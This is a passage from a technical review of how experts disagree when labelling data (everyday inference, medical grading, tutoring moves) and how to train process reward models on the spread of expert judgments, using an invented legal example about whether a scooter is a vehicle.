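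A written reason can expose a mistake that relabelling would miss. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had labellers explain their labels and later judge the explanations. They read a short text and decided whether a second sentence followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. This was everyday inference, not expert reasoning. The four labellers were the paper's first author and Master's students in computational linguistics.

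In the first round, four annotators each labelled 500 items, sometimes giving an item more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 labels with explanations. At least a month later, all four annotators saw every explanation, including their own, without the writers' names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which gave 7,732 judgments.

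The labellers approved 88.6% of their own labels. The other 11.4% includes cases where they answered "I don't know". They withdrew 18% of their "contradiction" labels and 16% of their "follows" labels, but only 6% of their "neither" labels.

The paper counts a label as an error only if nobody who gave it to that item still approved their own explanation. By this rule, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (14.7%) were errors. Removing the labels that annotators had withdrawn raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only labels that at least two of the annotator's three colleagues approved raised it to 0.69, but that increase is less informative because deleting labels that colleagues reject is very likely to increase agreement.

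Slips explained some of the disagreement, but much of it remained. The average item had 1.76 different labels before the second round and 1.50 after labellers withdrew their own slips.

Some withdrawn labels were clearly mistakes. One labeller explained a label on a text about Jesuits in Asia by writing that "the speaker does not understand", although the text has no such speaker. All four labellers rejected the label, including the one who had applied it.

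Another case is less clear. A text said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and a second sentence said they can cost as much as $5. One labeller called this a contradiction because the text gives a price in cents. She later rejected her own explanation, probably because the text gives only a minimum price. The paper counts her label as an error, although two of her three colleagues thought her explanation made sense.

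Other labellers' opinions only moderately predicted which labels people would withdraw. Weber-Genzel et al. ranked the 878 labels by how many approvals each had received from other labellers. Of the 100 with the fewest, 47 were errors in the judgment of the labellers who had chosen them. Ranking the labels by how many of the four labellers had chosen them did nearly as well, finding 42. Majority voting discards unpopular labels, yet more than half of the least popular ones were still defended by at least one labeller who had chosen them.

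The 11.4% isn't an estimate of how often experts make mistakes. The researchers took their items from a collection selected for disagreement among earlier labellers. The labellers also saw everyone's explanations while judging their own, so some may have withdrawn a label because a colleague's argument persuaded them, not because they noticed a slip. Measuring slips alone would have required the labellers to reread the items before seeing anyone else's explanations.

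The wording of the question would matter even more in law or ethics. A lawyer asked whether a colleague's reason "makes sense" may say no because she disagrees with it. She could instead say separately whether she agrees and whether a competent lawyer could hold that view.

### Supplying missing information

Two experts may disagree only because they filled a gap in the material differently. The best evidence for this comes from HealthBench, a collection in which physicians judge whether medical answers written by language models meet particular criteria. The physicians judge each answer as a whole, not its individual reasoning steps. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one combination of conversation, answer and criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

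For some of the conversations, other physicians had separately agreed on whether there was any uncertainty and where it came from. The table shows how often graders disagreed on the 8,526 cases from these conversations.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | – |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 times (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25) |
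| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 times (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06) |

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that closing information gaps could reduce disagreement, which is plausible, but nobody supplied the missing details and asked the physicians to grade again. The criteria may also have differed between the groups. Disagreement was highest, at 30%, on criteria about seeking context, and conversations with missing context would naturally have more of these criteria. Some of the increase may therefore have arisen because it is hard to decide whether an answer asked for enough information.

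Open questions may still cause disagreement despite the result for genuine medical uncertainty, because the physicians were grading answers rather than settling the medical question. They could agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even if they would treat the patient differently. Criteria about hedging had the lowest disagreement of any group, at 19%. Similarly, lawyers would probably agree more often about whether a model had acknowledged that "vehicle" is ambiguous than about whether a scooter is a vehicle.

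Labellers should also be able to report missing information instead of guessing. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) lets model judges answer "cannot assess" when a text gives too little information, and requires a reason for every verdict. Both measures would help human labellers too. If a lawyer rejects the scooter step because she imagines a child's toy, only her stated reason will reveal that assumption.

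### Rewriting the instructions

Experts also disagree because instructions leave something undefined. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two education researchers with doctorates and long teaching experience labelled what tutors were doing in mathematics lessons, such as giving a hint or asking a student to explain. They chose from 29 types of tutoring move or left the utterance unlabelled, and did not judge its quality.

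The coders worked independently with an early codebook and disagreed on 336 of 825 utterances, or 41%. They then discussed each dispute until they agreed, and used their decisions to improve the codebook over the following six months.

He and colleagues tested versions of the codebook by having six language models label 4,032 other utterances and comparing their labels with the experts' consensus. Average accuracy was 53.4% with the early codebook and 57.8% with the version the experts had developed over six months. Accuracy rose to 64.9% with a version of the early codebook that a language model had revised using the experts' labels and reasons for 120 difficult utterances. Each expert spent about three hours providing those labels and reasons.

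These results suggest that explaining difficult cases is an efficient way to find gaps in instructions. But the percentages measure how well models match the experts, not how well the experts match each other. To test whether the new codebook removed the experts' disagreements, two experts would have to label new utterances independently with each version. Ideally they would be new experts, because the original pair had spent months learning each other's habits.

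The experts never revisited a consensus label, even if they later changed the rule behind it. For 6.1% of utterances they had accepted more than one label, but the test counted only the first, so it could mark a model wrong for choosing a label that both experts accepted.

The size of a disagreement can suggest what to rewrite in the labelling instructions. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied labels on ordered scales. They call a gap of one level from the gold label *boundary ambiguity* and a gap of two or more levels *conceptual misidentification*. Examples on either side of a boundary may help with the first, while the second may call for a clearer definition of what the scale measures.

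They had two education graduate students independently label 40 items in each of four tasks, including rating the grammar of learners' sentences. They then used the students' error rates to estimate how much of a language model's error came from the task itself. For each size of error, the formula is

$$P_{\text{task}} = \frac{P_{\text{human}}}{P_{\text{human}} + P_{\text{model}}} \times P_{\text{model}}$$

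where $P_{\text{human}}$ and $P_{\text{model}}$ are the shares of items that the students and the model got wrong by that amount. If the students are one level off on 10% of items and the model on 30%, the task accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the model's errors. The other 22.5 belong to the model.

The paper reports that this task share differed by less than one point between GPT-3.5 and the much stronger GPT-5 and treats this stability as support for the method. But some of that stability comes from the formula itself. If the model's error rate in the example falls from 30% to 20%, the task share falls only from 7.5 to 6.7 points. The formula also doesn't account for whether the students and the model made errors on the same items.

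More importantly, this method can't separate labelling error from reasoned disagreement, because it assumes that the gold label is right and attributes every departure by the students to the task. The researchers gave the students breaks and no time limit, which should have reduced slips, but the method would still count any that remained as ambiguity in the task. A large gap between two scores also needn't be a mistake. Two lawyers might give a step 2 and 5 out of 5 because they disagree about the law. A gap of one level might come from a slip or, as with the two readers of the *Book of Han*, from one reader being stricter than the other.

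### Letting experts discuss

Discussion can reveal slips and introduce better arguments, but people also give way because a colleague is senior, confident or more stubborn, or because they want to finish. The final label doesn't record why they agreed, so readers can't tell from the consensus labels of He and colleagues which of the 336 disputes ended because one expert had convinced the other.

The study also simulated these discussions by having two copies of GPT-4o debate for up to ten rounds, each starting with one expert's original label. They reached the experts' consensus in 52.1% of disputes. A coin toss would have matched the consensus about half the time if the experts had always settled on one of their two original labels. Among the debates that finished, the simulation did a little better, matching the consensus roughly 59% of the time. This rate fell to about 53% when the models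 also received profiles of the experts drawn from their doctoral theses.

This is weak evidence about the human discussions, because GPT-4o may have debated poorly and the experts knew things they hadn't written down. But the result shows that these models couldn't predict the experts' final positions from the original labels and the transcripts.

To test for deference, researchers can have labellers exchange written reasons without names, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did to reduce group pressure. They can also ask each expert to record a label privately after a discussion and again a month later. An expert who gives way in the discussion but returns to her old label in private was probably not persuaded.

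Another check is to compare the conclusions of separate groups. Suppose two panels of lawyers each discuss the same 40 disputed steps, and the members of each panel end up agreeing on every step. If the panels match on 36 steps, discussion is probably leading lawyers towards the same conclusions. If they match on 22, each panel's consensus reflects little more than who was on it, since coin flips would produce about 20 matches. Even 36 matches wouldn't prove that the labels are right, because both panels might defer to the same leading textbook.

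### Dividing up the variance

The checks so far concern particular labels. To find out how much of the disagreement in a whole dataset comes from each source, researchers can divide the variance in the labels:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{step}} + \sigma^2_{\text{labeller}} + \sigma^2_{\text{step × labeller}} + \sigma^2_{\text{occasion}}$$

The step term covers differences between steps that everyone sees, such as one step being plainly worse than the rest. The labeller term covers how strict each labeller is in general. The interaction term covers an individual's lasting reaction to a particular step, such as a lawyer's conviction that a scooter isn't a vehicle. The occasion term covers variation that would disappear or change if the same person labelled the same step again.

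Separating an expert's own inconsistency from lasting differences between experts requires repeated labels. Suppose two lawyers disagree on 30% of steps, and each changes 20% of her own labels when she relabels the steps. For pass/fail labels coded 1 and 0, the variance within a step is half the rate of disagreement, so it is 0.15 between lawyers and 0.10 within one lawyer. About two thirds of the apparent disagreement between the lawyers is therefore inconsistency, and the other third reflects lasting differences in strictness and in their views of particular steps.

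Borgohain and Mariathas carried out this kind of analysis on HealthBench, but without repeated labels. Physician identity explained 2.4% of the variance in labels and criterion identity explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was at the level of the case. The low physician figure is good evidence that differences in physicians' general strictness weren't the main problem. Physicians may still have applied particular criteria in their own ways, since adding a term for this accounted for about half of the variance first attributed to the criterion.

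The remaining 81.8% of the variance includes differences between cases that physicians agree on as well as disagreement between physicians, because the model had terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the case. If one answer clearly tells a patient to call an ambulance and another clearly doesn't, all graders may label both correctly, but the difference between the answers still adds to this variance.

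The published figures allow a rough correction. Physicians disagreed on about 22% of pairs of judgments of the same case, which means a within-case variance of 0.11, or about 61% of the total variance of 0.181. The other 39% comes from differences between cases that physicians agree on. The criterion explains at most 15.8 points of that 39%, so at least 23 points of the 81.8% also come from these agreed differences.

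Borgohain and Mariathas describe the limit on agreement as largely structural, but their data don't establish this, because no physician graded the same case twice. The part of the remainder that reflects disagreement could come from lasting differences in how physicians judge particular cases, or from one-off errors that rereading would correct. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that they can't separate the two, and suggest that one-off variation might make up 20% to 40% of the remainder, based on the pathologists' 53% consistency on atypia. The same pathologists were much more consistent on other diagnoses, so the true share could be lower.

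The paper also found that medical specialty, the wording of cases and other features predicted little of the disagreement. This doesn't support the structural explanation over labelling error, because random mistakes would be hard to predict too. More data of the same kind wouldn't help much either, since 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. When two physicians disagree, nobody can tell whether one of them made a mistake or a larger group would also have been divided.

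The everyday-inference dataset is better suited to this analysis because its labellers returned to their own work. Chew and colleagues found evidence in it of difficult items, lasting labeller tendencies and situational noise. They also found that some labellers were more likely to accept particular colleagues' explanations. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also found that the four labellers used the labels in different proportions and weren't interchangeable. However, four people are too few to estimate precisely how much labellers in general differ.

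Researchers need the labellers' reasons to tell which lasting differences are defensible and which are mistakes. Even a perfect division of the variance wouldn't show this.

### Working through one disputed step

An invented example combines these checks for step 2 of the scooter argument: "An electric scooter is a vehicle, since it has a motor and carries a person." Ten lawyers independently label this step among many others, so that they are less likely to remember it later. They answer "pass", "fail" or "undecided" and must give a reason. Any rereading has to happen before they see their colleagues' reasons, because afterwards they can't reread the step as if they hadn't seen them.

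| Stage | What happens | Pass | Fail | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First label | The lawyers work alone and split evenly | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2. Reread alone after six weeks | One lawyer withdraws a pass because she had thought the bylaw defined "vehicle"; another, who had failed the step, now finds both readings equally good | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3. Supply the facts | Everyone receives the full bylaw and the scooter's weight and speed; a lawyer who had imagined a child's toy changes from fail to pass | 5 | 4 | 1 |
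| 4. Clarify the question | A lawyer had failed the step for not mentioning the rule's purpose; after learning that step 3 covers purpose, he passes it | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 5. Exchange reasons without names | Nobody changes their label, but most lawyers accept two of the three remaining reasons for failing the step as competent | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 6. Discuss in two separate groups | One lawyer gives way and passes the step | 7 | 2 | 1 |
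| 7. Relabel privately a month later | The same lawyer returns to her original fail | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Only the lawyer who misremembered the bylaw at stage 2 has clearly made a labelling error. The undecided lawyer has not identified any mistake, so "undecided" describes his position better than either of his labels. The changes at stages 3 and 4 came from gaps in the researchers' materials. At stage 4, the researchers have to clarify which question they are asking without defining "vehicle", because a definition would answer the question for the lawyers.

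Two of the three remaining lawyers who fail the step say that a scooter is closer to a bicycle than to a car. Their colleagues accept this as a competent reading, so these labels are good candidates for reasoned disagreement. The third says that a scooter can't be a vehicle because its rider doesn't need a licence. Most of the others reject this reason, but he stands by it. By the definition above, his label isn't a labelling error, and the researchers should record both the label and his colleagues' objections. If he can cite a ruling that supports him, the others should see it and label the step again.

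Correcting these problems hardly increases agreement. Two lawyers picked at random would agree 44% of the time at the start, and 50% at the end if the undecided lawyer is left out. The final split is more useful than the first, though, because the researchers now know why each lawyer holds their position. They should record the cause of each change, so that others can check whether the researchers have dismissed a real disagreement as a slip.

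The full procedure takes almost 12 hours of lawyers' time to examine one step, at ten minutes per lawyer for each of the seven stages. If hundreds of steps are disputed, researchers could run all the stages on a random sample and ask only for reasons and a second reading on the rest.

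## How can a model learn the spread of expert judgments?

Lawyers may still disagree about a reasoning step after they have reread it, received the same facts and clarified the question. To train a model on that step, a researcher has to turn their labels into a training target. There are four main ways to do this: take a majority vote, estimate one hidden true label, train on the share of labellers who chose each option, or predict each labeller's answer separately. These methods differ mostly in what they assume about truth.

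Researchers have tested these methods on tasks such as everyday inference, irony and hate speech, mostly with labels from crowd workers or students. None of the experiments described here used expert labels on steps of legal, ethical or historical reasoning, so they can't show how well the methods would work with such labels.

### Looking for one true label

Suppose five lawyers label step 2 of the scooter argument, and three pass it. A majority vote turns this into a label of 1:

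$$\hat{y}_j = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_{ij} > \frac{1}{2}, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is lawyer $i$'s label for step $j$ (1 for pass, 0 for fail) and $n$ is the number of lawyers. A 3–2 vote gives the same target as a 5–0 vote. The method assumes that the step has a true label and that the majority will usually find it. It also gives every lawyer's label equal weight.

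The Dawid–Skene model, which A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, still assumes one true label per step but lets some labellers be more reliable than others. It treats the true label $z_j$ as hidden, and estimates it together with each labeller's error rates. With two labels, the probability that a step is sound is

$$\Pr(z_j = 1) = \frac{\pi \prod_i a_i^{y_{ij}}(1-a_i)^{1-y_{ij}}}{\pi \prod_i a_i^{y_{ij}}(1-a_i)^{1-y_{ij}} + (1-\pi)\prod_i (1-b_i)^{y_{ij}}\, b_i^{1-y_{ij}}}$$

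where $\pi$ is the share of all steps that are sound, $a_i$ is the chance that lawyer $i$ passes a sound step, and $b_i$ is the chance that lawyer $i$ fails an unsound one. Nobody knows these numbers in advance. The procedure usually starts from the majority labels and uses them to estimate each lawyer's error rates. It then recalculates the probability for every step, giving more weight to lawyers who seem accurate, and repeats both stages until the numbers settle.

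If half of all steps are sound and every lawyer is right 70% of the time, the 3–2 vote gives a probability of 0.70 that step 2 is sound. But if the three lawyers who passed the step are right only 60% of the time and the two who failed it are right 80% of the time, the probability drops to 0.17, and the model classifies the step as unsound despite the majority vote.

Separate error rates also help when some labellers are stricter than others. A pass from someone who passes nearly everything, like the more lenient reader of the *Book of Han*, gives the model very little information. But two labellers aren't enough to estimate all these rates from their labels alone, and many of the expert studies had only two.

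The model is less suitable when experts hold different defensible views. Suppose 100 lawyers label the step, each again right 70% of the time, and 60 call it sound while 40 reject it. The model then puts the odds that the step is sound at about 23 million to one. Kohli (2026) writes in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* that models of this kind discard information about how people disagree.

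The calculation also assumes that lawyers make mistakes independently, which would be wrong if they belonged to schools of thought. If three of the five always put a rule's wording first and the other two always put its purpose first, the model would probably classify the smaller school as inaccurate, and more labels of the same kind would only increase its confidence.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* describes step correctness as an intrinsic property and proposes a training method that corrects labels using the process reward model's own confidence. The method raised the average F1 score for judging steps by up to 27 percentage points. Treating correctness as intrinsic is reasonable where a step can be proved right or wrong. In the scooter case, the method could overwrite the minority's labels once the model had learned the majority's reading.

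### Training on the split itself

With a soft label, the target for step 2 is 0.6. The cross-entropy loss for the model's probability $q$ is then

$$L(q) = -0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

Let $q$ be the probability the model gives to the majority's judgment. If the label is a 60/40 split among experts, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is $-0.6/q + 0.4/(1-q)$, which is zero at $q = 0.6$. With the majority label, the loss is $-\log q$, which falls until $q$ reaches 1.

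| Model's probability of "pass" | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | **0.673** | 0.511 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.010 |

Training on the majority label pushes the model towards certainty about a step that two of the five lawyers rejected. Training on all five labels as separate examples has the same effect as training on the soft label, because the average loss is the same.

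With more than two options, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(h_j \,\|\, q_j) = \sum_k h_{jk}\log\frac{h_{jk}}{q_{jk}}$$

Here $h_{jk}$ is the share of labellers who chose option $k$ for step $j$, and $q_{jk}$ is the model's prediction. This loss differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that the model can't change, so the same prediction minimizes both. The ten lawyers who ended with six passes, three fails and one "undecided" would give a target of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

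Soft labels don't require a single true label, but they treat labellers as interchangeable members of some population. They also preserve labellers' mistakes. If one of the two lawyers who failed step 2 had misread the bylaw and would pass it on rereading, the target should be 0.8. A model can also predict 0.6 for a step it has no information about, because 0.6 is the average for all steps.

Kohli tested soft labels, which record the full spread of judgments, on 3,113 items of everyday inference, each labelled by 100 crowd workers. One model learned from soft labels and another from majority labels. On new items, the soft-label model's predictions were closer to the spread of workers' labels (KL divergence of 0.136 against 0.226). Its uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the workers' disagreement (0.643 against 0.487). It was about as accurate as the other model at predicting the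 majority label (77.8% against 76.9%).

A simpler way to make a model less certain is *label smoothing*, which moves every majority label slightly towards an even split, for example from 1 to 0.9. Kohli tried five strengths of smoothing, and none raised the correlation above 0.489. On the most disputed items, the strongest smoothing came closer to the workers' labels than soft labels did (a gap of 0.143 against 0.167), but on the clearest items it was much further away (0.265 against 0.121). Smoothing can't teach a model that step 2 is more contested than step 1, because it changes both labels by the same amount.

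In mathematics, Zhang and colleagues found that 0/1 labels worked substantially better than soft labels after they filtered their data. But each step's soft label was the share of eight model runs that succeeded, so even a correct step could score below 1. The result is therefore not evidence against using the share of experts who accept a step as its label.

Researchers could also use soft labels with the first-error convention. Gadetsky and colleagues describe the usual training objective for process reward models as predicting the position of the first error, with one extra position for "no error". If two of five lawyers think the scooter argument first goes wrong at step 2 and three find no error, the target could be 0.4 on step 2 and 0.6 on "no error". This would record the disagreement about step 2, but not what the two lawyers who found an error there think of steps 3 and 4.

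### How many experts does each step need?

The 0.6 in the example is only an estimate of how lawyers in general would divide. If the true share is $p$ and researchers pick $n$ lawyers at random, the standard error of the observed share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Size of panel | Standard error if the true share is 0.6 | Chance of a unanimous panel if experts are evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
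| 3 | 0.28 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.11 | Almost none |

A panel of three can't show whether an individual step is contested. Even if experts are evenly divided, all three will agree one time in four. If 60% of lawyers would pass the step, a majority of three will still fail it 35% of the time, and that minority view becomes the gold label. A panel of twenty is much better, but if 12 of them pass the step, the true share of lawyers who would pass it could still plausibly be from about 40% to 80%.

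When only a few experts judge a step and they all agree, a model trained on their votes can learn to be certain. Adding a small imaginary vote for each option partly corrects this. For example, if all three experts pass a step, adding half a pass and half a fail makes the target 3.5 / 4, or 0.875, instead of 1.

Training needs fewer labels per step than the standard errors suggest. Kohli drew smaller panels from the 100 workers and trained models on their labels. Models trained on all 100 workers' labels did better than models trained on majority labels, and Kohli measured how much of that improvement each panel size achieved.

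| Labels per item | Improvement in matching the spread (KL divergence) | Improvement in finding disputed items (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Three labels per item probably work as well as they do because chance errors partly cancel out over thousands of items. This helps less with a test set if researchers are checking whether the model is right about a particular step. Panels of three to five experts may therefore be enough for much of the training data, with larger panels for the test set.

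These numbers may be optimistic for a real project, because Kohli used all 100 labels on a separate set of items to decide when to stop training. Kohli also doesn't expect the exact thresholds to hold for other tasks, although a smaller experiment on the safety of chatbot conversations showed a similar pattern. In that experiment, three labels gave 90% of the improvement in matching the spread, but only 62% of that in finding disputed items.

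### Predicting each expert separately

Labeller-specific models keep track of who gave each label. A simple version predicts lawyer $i$'s label for step $j$ as

$$q_{ij} = \sigma(w_i \cdot v_j + c_i)$$

The vector $v_j$ is the model's representation of the step and is the same for every lawyer. The weights $w_i$ describe how lawyer $i$ responds to the step's features, $c_i$ describes how lenient the lawyer is in general, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The training loss sums the cross-entropy over only the labels that each lawyer gave. Another design learns a vector for each labeller and combines it with the representation of the text.

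These models rely on people judging consistently enough for their earlier labels to predict later ones. The labels don't have to be correct, so a model will learn a lawyer's habitual mistake as readily as a defensible interpretation.

Separate predictions for each expert can show more about a disagreement than a soft label does. Suppose the predicted chances that five lawyers will pass a step are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. These average 0.6 and suggest two camps. Five predictions of 0.6 would have the same average but suggest that all five lawyers are undecided. If the lawyers with the low numbers are the ones who put a law's purpose first, the model has learned a difference between schools of legal interpretation.

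### Scoring a predicted split

Accuracy against the majority label can't show whether a model has learned the spread of expert judgments. Calibration scores, which compare a model's confidence with how often it is right, can also mislead if they use majority labels. On that measure, Kohli's majority-label model had a smaller error than the soft-label model (0.036 against 0.098). But the soft-label model had the smaller error when Kohli compared the predictions with the full spread of labels (0.031 against 0.090).

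Several scores compare the predicted spread with the observed one. If three of five lawyers pass a step and a model predicts 0.9, the scores are:

- **Manhattan distance**, the sum of the absolute differences for each option: |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6.
- **Brier score**, the sum of the squared differences: 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.
- **KL divergence**: 0.31, the gap between the losses of 0.984 and 0.673 in the earlier table.

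All three measures are zero when the prediction matches the observed split. Wasserstein distance suits ratings on a scale better because it accounts for how far predictions are from the experts' ratings. If every expert gives a step 4 out of 5, predictions of 5 and 1 both have a Manhattan distance of 2, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 3, respectively.

When panels are small, predicting the true share doesn't always give the lowest average Manhattan distance. Suppose 80% of lawyers would pass a step and the test uses random panels of three. Predicting 0.8 gives an average distance of 0.41, while predicting 1 gives 0.40. The prediction of 1 scores slightly better, even though it leaves no room for dissent, because all three lawyers pass the step about half the time. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, because its average is lowest when the model predicts the true share.

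Even a perfect model will show some error against a small panel, because the panel's split differs from the true one by chance. Researchers should report the error a perfect model would likely show, so that readers can tell how much of the measured error comes from the model.

### The Learning with Disagreements shared task

The main public competition on these methods is Learning with Disagreements. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) report its third edition in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. It had four datasets and two tasks: predicting the spread of labels and predicting each person's labels. Fifteen teams submitted predictions, but only six did both tasks on all four datasets. For three of the datasets, crowd workers judged whether replies were ironic, online participants rated sarcasm, and four annotators rated whether pairs of questions meant the same thing. The fourth, on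 everyday inference, contains the first-round labels that Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected from the four labellers who later reviewed their own work.

The table compares the best system on each measure with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Lower numbers are better. The distances can't be compared across rows because the datasets use different scales and measures.

| What people judged | Number of labellers | Distance from the spread (best / baseline) | Error on individual labels (best / baseline) |
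|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.746 / 1.170 | 0.156 / 0.239 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.422 / 0.518 | 0.289 / 0.316 |
| Same meaning, from −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.983 / 3.231 | 0.080 / 0.362 |
| Everyday inference | 4 | 0.233 / 0.595 | 0.124 / 0.345 |

The improvement was much larger on the two datasets where the same four people labelled every item, as a panel of experts probably would. However, those four had explained their labels, and the leading systems used the explanations. A process reward model scoring a new step could use the lawyers' explanations of earlier steps, but it wouldn't have any for the new one.

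The three systems that ranked highest overall predicted each person's label first, then combined the labels into a spread. The winner gave a language model as many of each person's earlier labels as would fit in its prompt. Including these labels brought large gains, while including age, gender and similar traits made almost no difference. A lawyer's earlier labels may likewise be more useful than information about where she trained, though nobody has tested this.

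The systems in the competition had to predict labels only from people who had also supplied training data. The results therefore don't show whether a model could predict the labels of a lawyer who was not in the training data. Averaging a model's predictions for five lawyers who were in it would estimate those five lawyers' opinion, not the profession's.

The everyday-inference test also rewards systems for predicting mistakes, because it uses the original labels, including those that labellers later withdrew. A system that correctly predicted what people would say after rereading could lose points.

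### Fine-grained labels and unusual labellers

Predicting individuals' judgments is harder when they have more labels to choose from. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) compares the main types of model on a task where 164 crowd workers judged how two pieces of text relate, for example as cause or contrast. Each pair of texts received about ten labels, which the paper groups into either 5 broad classes or 17 finer ones.

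| Model | Accuracy on a given worker's labels, 5 classes | Accuracy, 17 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the majority label | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Trained on the spread of labels | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Separate output for each worker | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Learned vector for each worker | 0.84 | 0.44 |

The model with a vector for each worker predicted individual labels best with both 5 and 17 classes, but its accuracy fell by almost half with 17. It also predicted the overall spread better than the model trained on the spread when there were 5 classes (a Manhattan distance of 0.367 against 0.547), but clearly worse when there were 17 (1.187 against 0.878).

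The 0.84 is surprisingly high. The most common label among the model's predictions for each item matched only half of the workers' labels, so the model must have learned a great deal about each person. Yet it did as well on workers with an average of 93 training labels as on those with an average of 540. Another group should replicate this result before anyone relies on it.

Inconsistent workers explain some of the difficulty with finer classes. Two workers often chose "no relation", apparently when a pair was hard to interpret, and the model couldn't predict when they would. A lawyer might use a "neutral" label in the same way. Yung and colleagues also examined 300 labels by hand and attributed 31% to real ambiguity in the text, 15% to difficulties such as complex sentences or missed cues, 11% to error and 8% to task design. In the remaining 35%, the worker agreed with at least one of two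 others.

Pass/fail labels on reasoning steps would be closer to the 5-class task, while labels that name the type of flaw would be closer to the 17-class one. Experts may be more consistent than crowd workers, but judging by the pathologists who reread biopsies, we can't assume this on hard cases.

Labeller-specific models also tend to do worst on people with unusual views. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets of ratings on subjects such as hate speech, politeness and sentiment. None of the datasets contained labels on reasoning steps. For each labeller, the researchers measured how often other people rated the same text differently and how well each algorithm predicted that labeller's ratings.

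Squared prediction error rose by 0.025 of the squared length of the scale (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033) for each standard deviation by which a labeller disagreed more than average. On a scale from 1 to 5, that is an increase of 0.4. The result didn't depend on any one family of algorithms. Having fewer ratings from a person made no significant difference to the error.

The finding is a problem for perspectivism, since preserving minority views is one of the main reasons for modelling people separately. But the study can't show why unusual labellers are harder to predict. Some may have a coherent view that the algorithms failed to learn, while others may just be careless. In Yung and colleagues' study, too, accuracy with the finer classes was 0.25 for the workers who agreed least with the majority, against 0.44 for those who agreed most. Having some experts label the same steps twice would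 help distinguish coherent views from carelessness, because a model should be able to predict a lawyer who consistently takes an unpopular view.

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want better predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement. In an interpretive domain, following this advice could make prediction easier by removing the disagreements the model was supposed to learn. Defining "vehicle" in the scooter example would have this effect.

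### Can simulated labellers fill the gaps?

Hiring twenty lawyers to judge each step would be expensive, so one option is to hire five and have a language model simulate the other fifteen. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues tested this idea on hate speech and abusive messages in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025). They gave Llama2-13B, a model from 2023, descriptions based on the original human labellers and asked it to label the texts as each person would.

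The simulated people agreed with one another too much. On tweets about Brexit, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the six humans and between 0.58 and 0.81 for the individual personas, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. On chatbot conversations that gender studies experts had labelled, it was 0.65 for the humans and between 0.60 and 0.91 for the personas.

The personas also didn't match the people they were meant to represent. Of the eight personas for the chatbot data, one resembled seven of the eight human labellers, another resembled the eighth, and the other six resembled none of them. In the Brexit data, a persona described as a male Muslim migrant was closest to two labellers from the comparison group of researchers with a Western background.

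Adding personas like these to a panel would make experts appear to agree more than they do. A newer model might do better, and simulating a lawyer's reasoning may differ from simulating a reaction to abuse. Researchers could test a newer model by withholding some lawyers' labels from it and checking whether the simulated lawyers disagree about the same steps as the real ones, as often and for the same reasons.

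### Existing step scorers for interpretive domains

We know of no process reward model trained on the spread of experts' labels for reasoning steps in law, ethics or history, though one may exist. The closest examples use a single label or score, usually from another language model.

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, including law, philosophy and history. They labelled the data by giving Llama-3.1-70B the correct answer to each question and having it look for the first bad step in each solution. After checking 90 of its judgments by hand, they estimated that about 75% of the solutions in the whole dataset had correct labels. When they removed both the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps, agreement on solutions originally marked as correct fell from 83% to 7%. This suggests that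 the method may be unreliable for open legal and ethical questions, which have no answer key.

On law questions, using the trained model to select answers improved accuracy by 7.9% over choosing the most common answer, compared with 1.3% for a process reward model trained on mathematics. This shows that step scores can be useful outside mathematics. However, the test checked only the final answers, so it doesn't show whether lawyers would agree with the step scores.

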